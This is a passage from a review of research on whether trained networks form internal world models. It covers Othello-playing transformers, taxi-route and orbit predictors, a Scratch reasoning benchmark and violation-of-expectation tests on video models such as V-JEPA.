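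The new coding also made the intervention much simpler. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activity at each layer, without a step-by-step search. This left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the older method. They also erased discs by adding the direction for "empty", which left an average of 0.02 errors.

### What a probe's score can and can't establish

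A probe may fail only because the researcher tested for the wrong quantity. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions" and give an example from physics. Suppose a network that computes gravity has a unit that stores the square of the distance between two objects. A linear probe for distance would do badly, but a probe for the squared distance, which the force depends on, would succeed. Nobody has a complete list of the quantities a network might use to represent a car or a bag on the road.

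Whether an edit works also depends on the method. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar tried to change the board represented inside a network trained on chess games (*Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, 2026). Edits with linear probes succeeded 88% of the time. Edits with sparse autoencoders, which break the network's activity into features without using labels, succeeded 41% of the time. Someone who had tried only sparse autoencoders might have concluded that the network had no editable board.

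Conversely, a successful probe can mislead. Even in the untrained network, a linear probe was wrong for only 27% of squares, compared with 47% for always answering "empty". The network's activity therefore contained information about the board, yet more than 90% of its top moves were illegal.

The trained network uses its internal board, but perhaps not for every prediction. From about the thirtieth move, Nanda and colleagues often found the legal moves in an earlier layer than the complete board, and even in an earlier layer than the squares that made those moves legal. By then most squares are full and an empty one is increasingly likely to be a legal move, so a simpler method may often be enough to find legal moves. Editing the board late in the game still changed the predictions correctly, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 for the original predictions. Nanda and colleagues suggest that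 the network has more than one way of finding legal moves.

### Many local rules instead of one procedure

*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) argues that the network probably combines a very large number of rules, each tied to a small part of the board, rather than using a single procedure that works for every square. A programmer would write such a procedure in a few lines that place the disc, look in each of the eight directions, and flip any trapped discs.

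One of the rules they found applies when the latest move was A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The network then shifts its representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards belonging to the player who just moved. The rule is reasonable because the move must have trapped at least one disc, but the trapped discs may lie in another direction. When the rule is wrong, later layers usually correct the error. The board that a probe reads often changes back and forth over the eight layers before it settles, as one would expect if the network were adding up many fallible rules.

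The second half of the network contains rules for legal moves. Othello has 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, such as a particular diagonal of the opponent's discs that ends in one of the player's own. For 75% of these patterns, Lin and colleagues found a single unit that detected the pattern almost perfectly, and a slightly looser standard raised the share to 91%. Switching off such a unit in the middle layers lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5 percentage points and barely changed the probabilities of other moves. Other units respond mainly to how many moves have been played, which is useful because a corner, for example, can't be a legal move at the very start.

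Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), including two of the 2024 researchers, automated the search in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*. They fitted a short decision tree, a sequence of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each unit. In one late layer, the trees predicted the activity of 913 of the 2,048 units well. Switching off the units for one pattern cut the matching move to below 1% of its original probability in 7.7% of cases, compared with 0.8% when a different pattern made the same move legal. These figures exclude the squares near the centre, where the method worked less well. The effect is specific to the pattern, but in most cases the move kept much of its probability, so the network must also have other mechanisms.

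The evidence for local rules is therefore good, at least in the later layers. It counts against a single general procedure for computing and using the board, but the probes and edits still show that the network represents the board. The local rules also depend on that representation, since a rule that detects a diagonal of "yours" discs ending in a "mine" disc requires those squares as its input. Singh and colleagues describe the early layers as building the board and the later ones as applying rules to it. In 2025, Quanta Magazine compared researchers who look for a coherent board to people who hope for a whole elephant and find bits of snake, tree and rope, which goes too far for this network.

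The network's design may also rule out the programmer's procedure. Updating a board move by move can take 60 sequential steps, and the network has only eight layers. It also can't update the finished board from the previous move. If that board is complete only at layer 6, layer 6 can't use it to work out the next one, because each layer receives only the output of earlier layers. Commenters on the 2024 analysis made this point. One added that any program that runs many checks at once will look like unrelated local tests, even if a short description could generate them all.

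Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, describes a mechanism that fits these limits. Attention heads copy each square's approximate colour from earlier moves, giving more weight to recent moves and to moves that flipped the square. This account matched what the attention layers did for about 82% of filled squares. Maar also tested whether units with simple rules do the flipping, by keeping only the units whose rule applied to a move and replacing the others with their average activity. In most layers this worked no better than replacing every unit with its average. Maar treats the result as mild evidence against the local-rules account and says the code may have had a bug.

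Which account is right matters most for unfamiliar cases. A general procedure would also work on a 10 by 10 board, while rules tied to particular squares would not, and there might be no rule for a rare pattern. Lin and colleagues suggest that such gaps could explain the network's few illegal moves. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) measured the total probability that the network assigns to illegal moves, not just how often its top choice is illegal. This total stays low for most of the game but reaches 7.1% at move 58. Probes also read the board less accurately late in the game, so the cause could be a less accurate internal representation of the board as well as missing rules.

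### Other networks and other rules

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven language models, including GPT-2, T5, Mistral and LLaMA-2. The models learned to play legal moves, and their representations of the squares were very similar. Yuan and Søgaard report matching these representations between models with up to 99% accuracy. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one design, but the matching compares the models with each other, not with the true board, so two models could agree because they make the same mistakes.

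More detailed work on the original network suggests that its board is more than a collection of separate facts. A linear probe needs 192 directions, one for each of three states on each of 64 squares. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built the same readout from reusable parts. Their probe has one vector r for each square and one vector f for each state, and it turns the network's activity into a matrix B. The score for square s being in state c is

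r_s · B f_c

This probe was also about 99% accurate, with 43% fewer adjustable numbers than the linear one. Its training included no information about the board's layout, yet its vectors for the squares formed a curved sheet with the rows and columns in order. When the researchers edited several squares at once, almost no errors remained, though they tried many edit strengths for each test position, which makes success easier.

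In ordinary Othello, a given list of moves always leads to the same board. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on two games at once. In one variant, a move flips only the outermost two of the discs it traps, so the same list of moves can produce two different boards, depending on the game. The network has to infer from the moves which game is probably being played.

The network represented the board in largely the same way for both games. Probes trained on one game could be used to edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probes. The two representations differed mainly on squares where the rules would give different discs, and a small group of components in the middle layers determined which rules the network applied. Chawla and colleagues measured how the network divided probability between moves legal only in ordinary Othello and moves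 legal only in the other game. The ordinary Othello moves normally got 48%. Steering the middle-layer components one way raised that share to 68%, and steering them the other way cut it to 1%.

They also trained one network on both ordinary Othello and a copy of the game with scrambled names for the squares. The probe directions for the two games looked unrelated, but after a single rotation in each layer they matched almost perfectly. Identifiability theorems allow this kind of ambiguity.

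Another variant removes trapped discs instead of flipping them and allows many more moves, so its random games rarely stay legal in ordinary Othello for long. The researchers expected fewer than one in 20 million of these games to remain legal in both after move 12. When they gave the network longer move lists that were legal in both games, a probe could read the ordinary board with about 99% accuracy but the variant's board with only 67%. Such a list almost certainly comes from ordinary Othello, so tracking the variant's board would have done little to improve the network's predictions during training.

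### A small world with nothing missing

The original experiment meets the definition of a world model that Li, Viégas and Wattenberg proposed in 2025, since a simple readout of the network's activity gives the state of the board. The edits go beyond that definition by showing that the network uses its representation of the board. After an edit, the network predicts which moves would be legal if one disc were a different colour, which answers a limited what-if question. So training on prediction alone, with no labels for the hidden state, can produce a detailed representation of that state. The results of the edits to unreachable boards count against the view that such networks learn only surface statistics.

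But Othello is an unusually easy world to recover. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes it as a deterministic process in which a fixed rule turns the list of moves into a board. The network's input therefore contains everything needed to compute the board, whereas the photograph of the bag does not show whether it holds cement. Othello also has only 64 squares with three possible states each, its rules never change during a game, and the move list contains no noise.

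The random games helped as well. They cover far more kinds of positions than games between people trying to win, and the researchers could generate as many as they liked. Ordinary driving records, by contrast, contain few of the situations that matter most.

Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, object that finding a board inside a network does not explain why it emerges, or what a network would learn in a domain without a board. Mitchell, in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2* (2025), accepts some evidence of world models in narrow domains such as Othello, but considers the case for abstract world models in large language models weak. The Othello results don't settle the dispute about language models, since a network that can recover a small, exact world from 20 million games could still fail to recover a large, partly hidden one.

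Even within Othello, the result depends on the training data. The network trained on championship games made illegal moves about 500 times as often as the one trained on random games, and its board was harder to read. It also had far fewer games to learn from, so the comparison can't show whether the number or the kind of games mattered more. Cao and colleagues recount that a network trained on championship games also failed a test of coherence, because it did not treat the same board as the same state when different openings had led to it.

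## Route and orbit predictors tested for the map and the law behind their data

A city's street network is a larger hidden structure than an Othello board, and ordinary journeys cover it much less evenly than random games cover the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on taxi directions in Manhattan, then tested whether the networks' predictions were consistent with a single street map.

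### Directions without a map

The study's map of Manhattan has 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 stretches of street. Each training example gives a starting intersection and a destination, then lists the turns between them as compass directions, such as "north, north-west, east". The network predicts the next item in the list. It receives neither the map nor the taxi's position along the way, so that position is a hidden cause of which turns are legal.

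Vafa and colleagues trained separate networks on three kinds of route. *Shortest paths* connect the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides. *Noisy shortest paths* connect the same kind of points after street lengths are randomly changed to imitate traffic. *Random walks* are sequences of legal turns chosen at random.

For all three networks, the top prediction was a legal turn nearly 100% of the time. The network trained on shortest paths found the true shortest path for 97% of new pairs of intersections.

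But a system can make legal moves without any information about the state. Suppose two people play Connect 4 on a board with 1,000 rows and continue until it is full. A program that picks one of the seven columns at random will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

### Two measures of coherence

Vafa and colleagues based their measures on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result about formal languages. It implies that two states are the same if and only if the same sequences of moves are legal from both. The sequence that distinguishes two states may be long. For example, two corners on an avenue can allow the same next turn even though one is two blocks from the end and the other is ten.

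Four two-way streets around a square block are enough to show how the measures work. A taxi starts at the north-west corner.

*Sequence compression* measures whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes to the same place. For example, "east, south" and "south, east" both lead to the south-east corner, where the legal turns are north and west. The researchers counted a turn as allowed if the network gave it a probability above 1%. If the network gave "west" 40% after the first route but 0.2% after the second, it would fail because it treated one corner as two places. In the real test, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations after one route, and the network failed if any of them included a turn it would not allow after the other route.

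*Sequence distinction* measures whether the network distinguishes different places. "East" leads to the north-east corner, where the taxi can go west or south. "South" leads to the south-west corner, where it can go north or east. So "west" and "south" are legal only after the first route. Suppose that after "east" the network allows "west" and "north-east", where there is no street, but not "south". After "south", it allows exactly the two legal turns. The network shows one of the two real differences, "west", so its *recall* is 1/2. Its *precision* is also 1/2, because it shows two differences, "west" and "north-east", and only "west" is real.

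| Training routes | Top turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The random-walk network told places apart almost perfectly but passed the compression test only half the time. It always passed when the test covered just the next turn, so its failures came from later turns.

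These scores depend a lot on the 1% cut-off. At 0.01%, the random-walk network scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both parts of distinction, while the shortest-path network scored between 0.29 and 0.36 on all three. The evidence of incoherence is therefore much stronger for the networks trained on shortest paths.

### Impossible streets and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk network generate routes between 6,400 random pairs of intersections, then drew a map from the routes to show the network's errors. The mapping algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a route took a turn that doesn't exist, it added the street that let the route continue for longest.

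The map had streets labelled "north-west" that ran east, and streets that could exist only as flyovers above others. About a fifth of the routes were invalid. When the researchers added random errors to correct routes at the same rate, the map built from them was much closer to the real one, so the network's errors were not just occasional slips in writing down a direction.

They then tested the networks on detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn that left some way to reach the destination. The table gives the percentage of routes that were still valid.

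| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |

A driver with a map could recover from any of these detours. The network trained on shortest paths usually couldn't, even when only one turn in ten was forced, although it had seemed the best at navigating ordinary trips.

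Li and colleagues' Othello networks differed in a similar way. The network trained on random games scored 0.98 on compression, and at least 96% of its games stayed legal however often the researchers replaced its moves. The network trained on championship games scored 0.00, and only 5% of its games stayed legal when the researchers replaced one move in ten.

Random training data therefore seem to help a lot. The noisy-shortest-path network was the same size as the random-walk network and, counting repeated passes, trained on more data (about 8.4 billion items compared with 4.7 billion), but it still failed. The comparison with the shortest-path network is unfair, because the random-walk network was about 17 times larger and had far more data. Shortest paths, even noisy ones, rarely take a taxi somewhere it had no reason to go, as a detour does.

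### A good map and a weak signal for position

An illegal turn can result from an error in the network's map or from an error in tracking the taxi's position on a good map. To find out which, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk network. For each intersection, they averaged the activity over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction u. By comparing activity on new routes with these averages, they could identify the taxi's position with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections.

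They also intervened. When the taxi was at intersection X, one move from its destination, they edited the activity h to place it at T, which was also one move from the destination but required a different turn:

h′ = h + 1.5 u_T − 1.5 u_X

The network then chose the correct turn from T in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the edit, and did so only 8% of the time when the edit used a randomly chosen intersection.

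Beckmann and colleagues looked for streets by inserting the direction for one intersection, giving the network a turn, and checking which intersection's direction grew most. It was the correct next intersection for 77% of the 8,934 streets they tested. They also found a separate signal for the compass bearing of the destination. Without that signal, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but success on trips of 18 to 32 moves fell from 94% to 23%.

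The illegal turns seem to come from overlap between the directions that represent intersections. The network fits about 4,500 of these directions mostly into 244 dimensions, so they can't all be far apart. If the signal for the current intersection weakens, the signal for another can become stronger, and the network may then output a turn that is legal only at that other intersection.

This happens mainly on journeys unlike those in training. The routes behind the strange map started a median of 32 moves from their destination, compared with 9 in the training data. They were also 50 times as rich in situations where the taxi had made at least 60 moves and still had at least 20 to go. These situations made up 5.4% of those on such routes but accounted for 57% of the illegal turns.

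Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, each pair meeting at a shared intersection. They could read the correct intersection from inside the network after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the compression test. When they kept the routes but moved the destination further away, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17. The test therefore measures how well the network handles a hard journey as well as whether it recognises a place.

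Still, the position signal explains only part of the problem. Strengthening the correct signal after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69. The success rate on a severe detour test, which forced the least likely legal turn, rose only from 63% to 72%.

The defence also covers only the random-walk network. The conclusion that the networks trained on shortest and noisy shortest paths had not recovered the street map still holds. In those networks, Beckmann and colleagues could identify just 13% and 17% of intersections, respectively, with 90% accuracy, and almost no route remained valid after the severe detours. The earlier probe's 91% and 92% are averages over positions on routes, so busy intersections probably raised them.

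Because its training is random, the network learns to wander. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, its routes were on average 3.7 times as long as necessary. Beckmann and colleagues reduced this to 1.3 times by adjusting a single direction in the network's activity, though slightly fewer trips then ended at the destination.

Other researchers have kept the random walks and changed the training task. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) trains the network to predict its own next internal state as well as the next turn, and reports a compression score of 0.71. Beckmann and colleagues found a smaller gain with this method, from 0.52 to 0.56, but the method also made the streets easier to read from the network's activity. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that a method that includes predicting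 several turns at once improved compression and made the network more resistant to detours.

### From orbits to forces

A street map is a collection of separate facts, whereas a law of physics covers any number of cases with one formula. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where the planets would be. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between planet and star,

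F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Newton's law also applies to many problems that ellipses don't help with.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues tested whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this law. They simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a star and trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable numbers to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position in systems outside its training data.

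They then used an *inductive-bias probe*. A learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to adopt when many rules fit the examples. To test for it, the researchers trained the network a little further on a small new task (*fine-tuning*) and checked which quantities its guesses about other cases depended on. Unlike an ordinary probe, this one changes the network.

The block of four streets can illustrate this too. A researcher gives each corner a random value, 0 or 1, and fine-tunes a taxi network on a few routes, each paired with the value of the corner where it ends. If the answer for "east, south" is 1, a network that relies on location should also answer 1 for "south, east". After repeating this with many random sets of values, the researcher calculates

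- respect for state = P(same guess, given the same place)
- distinction of state = 1 − P(same guess, given different places)

and rescales both so that 1 is perfect. A network that always gave the same answer would score well on the first and badly on the second.

For orbits, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues made 100 small tasks whose answers were simple functions of that state. They also trained a much simpler comparison model that received the true state as input. If the network relied on the state, it should have given similar answers wherever the comparison model did. But it often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for very similar ones.

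### Five formulas for gravity

The researchers also fine-tuned the orbit network to predict the force. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest badly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems and applied *symbolic regression*, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to its predictions for other systems. They did this for five random samples, which they called galaxies.

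| Sample | Formula that best fits the predicted force |
|---|---|
| True law | m₁m₂ / r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

Three of the five formulas don't include distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when applied to a model with access to the true state, so the search itself works.

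All five samples in the table came from the predictions of one fine-tuned network. When no short formula fits well, small differences between samples can change which one comes out best. The variation is better evidence that the predictions follow no simple law than that the network contains five theories of gravity.

Newton's law presumably appears many times in the training data of large language models, so Vafa and colleagues ran a smaller test on three of them (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the correct force at 10 of them, and had to predict the rest. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces. The masses are constant within a single system, so one known value is enough to find k in the formula k/r². Most of the predictions were still poor, and the formulas fitted to them were simpler than the orbit network's but also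 wrong. These models date from 2025, and the test covered only five systems.

Posner, Lei and Schölkopf (2026), in *From Observation to Insight*, call the orbit result the starkest example of the gap between prediction and explanation. But a network can score poorly on the inductive-bias probe even when its earlier training was useful. Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to Othello transformers. A trained one scored 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards, no better than an untrained one, which scored 0.71 and 0.84. When they fine-tuned both to report which player had more discs, the trained network was right 96% of the time and the untrained one 75%.

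They also found that the trained network may instead rely on which moves are legal next, because it tended to give similar answers for different boards that allowed the same next moves. Similarly, intersections with the same legal turns usually have similar directions in the taxi network's activity. Beckmann and colleagues argue that this is useful, because confusing two such intersections does not make the next turn illegal. Their results also show that a network can group places this way and still represent each one separately.

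### Reading the network or rewriting it

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, object that fine-tuning can destroy the knowledge it is supposed to reveal. They repeated the orbit experiment, but first trained a linear probe to read the force from the unchanged network's activity. On 50 test sets with conditions outside the training range, the probe's answers had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces, compared with 0.05 for the network's own answers after full fine-tuning. A linear probe of the raw positions reached 0.45, so the network's processing accounted for much of the first probe's accuracy.

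Fine-tuning weakened the network's representation of speed and distance but not of mass. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. That is a good objection to the test on our own solar system, but the stars' masses varied by a factor of ten in the larger experiment that produced the five formulas.

Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that had failed to learn to predict simulations of exploding stars. A linear probe for internal energy was off by 140% on average. Full fine-tuning reduced the error to 18%, apparently because the network learned the new task from scratch.

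The linear probe's force estimates for the orbits were off by about 25% on average, and the formula fitted to them contained 1/r² plus an unexplained remainder. Internò and colleagues also didn't edit the force representation inside the network to see whether the predicted orbit changed, so their result shows that the network contains information about the force, but not that it uses that information.

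Whether the network "knows" Newton's law therefore depends partly on the intended use. It is best to study the network unchanged to find out what it represents. But for anyone who plans to fine-tune it with a little data from a new task, its behavior after fine-tuning is what matters, and in the 2025 study it behaved badly.

### Two past positions instead of a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) changed the training to make the force easier to learn. The 2025 network had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a list of numbers that initially had no relation to the lists for nearby bins, so it had to learn which bins were neighbours. Liu and colleagues found that it had learned this only roughly. A linear readout from the lists explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, and a circular orbit reconstructed this way was blurred.

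They therefore gave new transformers the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up from step to step and sometimes sent the planet into the sun. They added random noise to the inputs during training, which taught the networks to correct such errors. With both changes, the networks predicted better than those that used bins, but they still represented the force only approximately.

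The last change was to limit the network to the two most recent positions. For a short time step Δt, Newtonian motion follows

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position relative to the star and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the pull of gravity. With only two positions to go on, the network needs something equivalent to the force to predict the third.

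| Past positions available | Variation in force explained by a linear probe | Variation in the ellipse's shape explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% |

With a hundred positions, the network could fit an ellipse and continue along it, as Kepler might have done. Fitting an ellipse also gave more accurate predictions, because it is less sensitive to noise. Training that rewards only prediction therefore does little to favor Newton's description in a network with a long memory.

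Liu and colleagues could choose a memory of two positions only because they knew what kind of law they wanted. They also gave every star the same mass. Two positions give a planet's velocity but not how strongly the star pulls on it, so a network with this memory could not have predicted orbits around the stars of varying mass in the 2025 study. Their result shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the force of gravity very accurately, but not that it can work out how the force depends on mass.

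### Working out consequences when the rules are visible

The taxi and orbit networks had to discover the rules from examples. *SCRATCHWORLD* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) tests whether language models can work out what follows from rules, including rules they can read. It uses 892 questions about projects in Scratch, a system for building games and animations from blocks of code. Running each project gives the exact answer.

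In one example, the player moves a basket to catch apples. The basket is at x = 208 and the score is 7. The right arrow key would move it 40 to the right, but the edge of the screen stops it at 240, where it catches an apple. The score rises to 8, and a penguin changes costume. In total, 6 of the 496 recorded facts about the game change, so a model that predicted no change would get 98.8% of them right.

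Lin and Zhang therefore count a predicted change as correct only if the new value is correct. The score is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of predicted changes that are correct and R is the share of real changes that the model predicted correctly. A model that predicts only that the basket will be at 248 scores zero. A model that predicts only that it will be at 240 has P = 1 and R = 1/6, so it scores 29%.

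Lin and Zhang tested seven leading models of mid-2026, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On simple artificial projects, the best score was 30.0% when the models were given only the current state and 55.4% when they were also given the whole program. On projects made by Scratch users, no model got any changed value right. More reasoning effort and access to tools helped some models but not others.

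The models did much better when they could read the program, so not knowing the rules was part of the problem. But even then the best one missed nearly half the available credit. Since the test measures only answers, the remaining errors could come from a poor internal record of the game or, as in the random-walk taxi network, from a good one that the model doesn't use reliably.

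## Models trained on video and what they learn about physical objects

The taxi and orbit networks received a few symbols or coordinates at each step. A frame of video contains more than a hundred thousand numbers, and none of them marks where one object ends and the next begins. Researchers have asked whether a network trained without labels, only to predict missing pieces of video, will represent objects that persist, fall and block one another.

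### Predicting pixels or predicting a representation

VideoMAEv2, a network from 2023, learns from video much as MAE learns from pictures, by predicting the pixels of hidden parts. A ball 15 pixels wide covers about 0.35% of a 224-by-224-pixel frame, so leaves blowing in the background can add far more to the error than the ball does. Nobody can predict the position of every leaf, but each wrongly predicted leaf still adds to the network's error.

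In 2022 Yann LeCun, then at Meta, proposed the *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), which predicts a representation instead. In V-JEPA, the version for video, an encoder f turns the visible part of a clip into a representation. Another encoder, f̄, does the same for the whole clip, and a predictor p has to work out what f̄ produces for the hidden part. Training minimises

‖p(f(visible part)) − f̄(hidden part)‖₁

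where the bars mean the total size of the differences. The encoders can reduce this error by leaving the leaves out of the representation. They could also reduce it to zero by producing the same numbers for every clip, a failure called *collapse*. V-JEPA avoids this in practice by making f̄ a slowly changing average of past versions of f.

A network that can leave details such as leaves out of its representation can also leave out a cause that matters, such as the mass of a bag. The mass changes later frames only when something pushes the bag. If pushes are rare in the training clips, or the mass barely affects the representation when they happen, tracking the mass hardly lowers the prediction error. Predicting pixels instead doesn't obviously help, since the mass changes few pixels too.

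### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists study what infants expect of objects by showing them a possible event and an impossible one, and measuring how long they look at each. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) applied this *violation-of-expectation* test to V-JEPA in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*. In one kind of video pair, a ball rolls behind a screen in both videos but reappears in only one.

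A network's "surprise" is its prediction error. V-JEPA receives a few frames and predicts the representation of the frames that follow. The researchers measure how far this prediction is from the representation of the actual frames. They average the error over each video in a pair, one possible and one impossible, and count the pair as correct if the impossible video has the higher average. Guessing would score 50%, and V-JEPA had no training on the task.

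The largest V-JEPA scored 98% on IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66% on GRASP, which is also computer-generated but covers more properties, and 62% on InfLevel-lab, which uses films of real objects. Garrido and colleagues also trained a smaller V-JEPA five times on instructional videos and broke its scores down by property. The breakdown gives the scores of untrained networks in brackets.

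| Property | IntPhys | GRASP | InfLevel-lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanence (objects don't vanish) | 85.7% (51.4%) | 70.7% (54.1%) | 72.1% (52.5%) |
| Continuity (objects don't jump) | 86.3% (51.2%) | 65.0% (55.0%) | – |
| Constant shape | 83.7% (51.7%) | – | – |
| Support (unsupported objects fall) | – | 98.1% (58.4%) | – |
| Gravity | – | 74.9% (55.3%) | No clear gain |
| Inertia | – | 62.0% (54.3%) | – |
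| Solidity (objects don't pass through each other) | – | No clear gain | No clear gain |
| Collision | – | No clear gain | – |
| Constant colour | – | No clear gain | – |

V-JEPA clearly beat untrained networks on permanence, continuity, constant shape and support, but not on solidity or collision, where two objects interact. The InfLevel-lab results for gravity and solidity are weak evidence of a gap in what the model learned, because those tests depend on an earlier clip that shows whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, so it no longer has that clip when the object drops.

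A V-JEPA model trained on only 128 hours of unique footage, repeated many times, still scored over 70% on every IntPhys property. Garrido and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that a system needs built-in knowledge of objects to learn intuitive physics. The kind of footage also matters, because V-JEPA scored close to chance when trained only on short clips of hand movements and similar actions.

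VideoMAEv2 did little better than an untrained network, as did two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL-72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had to name the impossible video in each pair. Those two models date from 2024, so their results are weak evidence about current ones. The comparison with VideoMAEv2 is also limited because it had different training data. An overlapping group at Meta later tested Cosmos-4B, a video generator that the group classed with the pixel predictors. It scored 85% on IntPhys, so predicting a representation may help, but it isn't the only way to pass.

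The scores also depend on how researchers run the test. For each property, Garrido and colleagues chose the number of past frames that gave the best result. They report that using two past frames for every property lowers V-JEPA's scores only slightly. But *Time-JEPA* (2026) used two past frames for every GRASP property and got only 50.7% for the original V-JEPA, which is chance level. The two groups may have tested different versions of the network.

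Comparing two nearly identical videos is easier than judging one. Given matched pairs of possible and impossible videos from the private IntPhys test set, the largest V-JEPA picked the wrong video in fewer than 0.3% of pairs. When the videos were not matched, it ranked a possible and an impossible video the wrong way round 19% to 30% of the time, depending on the physical property tested. People recruited online did so 24% to 38% of the time.

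### Longer disappearances and moving cameras

*IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of IntPhys, which had become too easy. It has 1,416 videos of about ten seconds each, with realistic scenes, a camera that often moves, and objects that stay out of sight for longer. Each scene has four videos. For example, in one video a ball rolls down a path, hits a brick and changes direction. In another, there is no brick and the ball rolls straight on. The other two swap these outcomes, so the ball either passes through the brick or changes direction with no brick there. A network therefore can't score well by favoring one trajectory.

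| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 53.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 57.5% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.8% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 49.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4% | 55.6% |
| People | – | 96.4% |

For most models, these are the best results from about a dozen settings, so they slightly overstate performance. Bordes and colleagues suspect that limited memory causes much of the problem, because a network that processes 16 frames at a time loses track of an object that stays hidden for longer. Camera movement alone can't explain the drop, since scores were also near chance with a fixed camera.

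A network may contain information that its prediction error doesn't reflect, so other researchers have tested the same networks with probes. *The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) reports that probes for telling possible from impossible IntPhys 2 videos reached only about 55% to 68% on every network it covers. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) reports 78.4% for V-JEPA 2 and 76.5% for VideoMAE, the pixel-predicting forerunner of VideoMAEv2, using a probe that can combine information across time. All the percentages in that comparison are consistent with a test set of 51 cases, so the two networks probably differed by a single case. Linear probes did far worse on both. If these results hold up, the large gap between JEPA and pixel prediction in the surprise test is partly due to a difference in what their prediction errors measure.

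Results also depend on where researchers measure the error. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) reports that a V-JEPA 2 predictor did best on the original IntPhys when it used representations from the encoder's middle layers rather than its final ones.

### A ball that stops where it should

High prediction error on an impossible event is good evidence of physical knowledge only if the impossibility caused the error. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026) tested this in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* with a simulated ball that falls towards either a solid platform or an opening. The ball then either stops at the platform's height or keeps falling.

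| | Ball stops | Ball keeps falling |
|---|---|---|
| Solid platform | Possible | Impossible |
| Opening | Impossible | Possible |

V-JEPA 2's average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling, whether or not there was anything to stop it. This was the right result over the opening, but on the platform the network had a higher error for a ball landing normally than for one passing through solid material. It may have predicted that the ball would keep falling regardless of the platform. A test that showed only balls stopping in mid-air would have made the same network look competent, which is a reason for caution about the 98% that the earlier V-JEPA scored for support.

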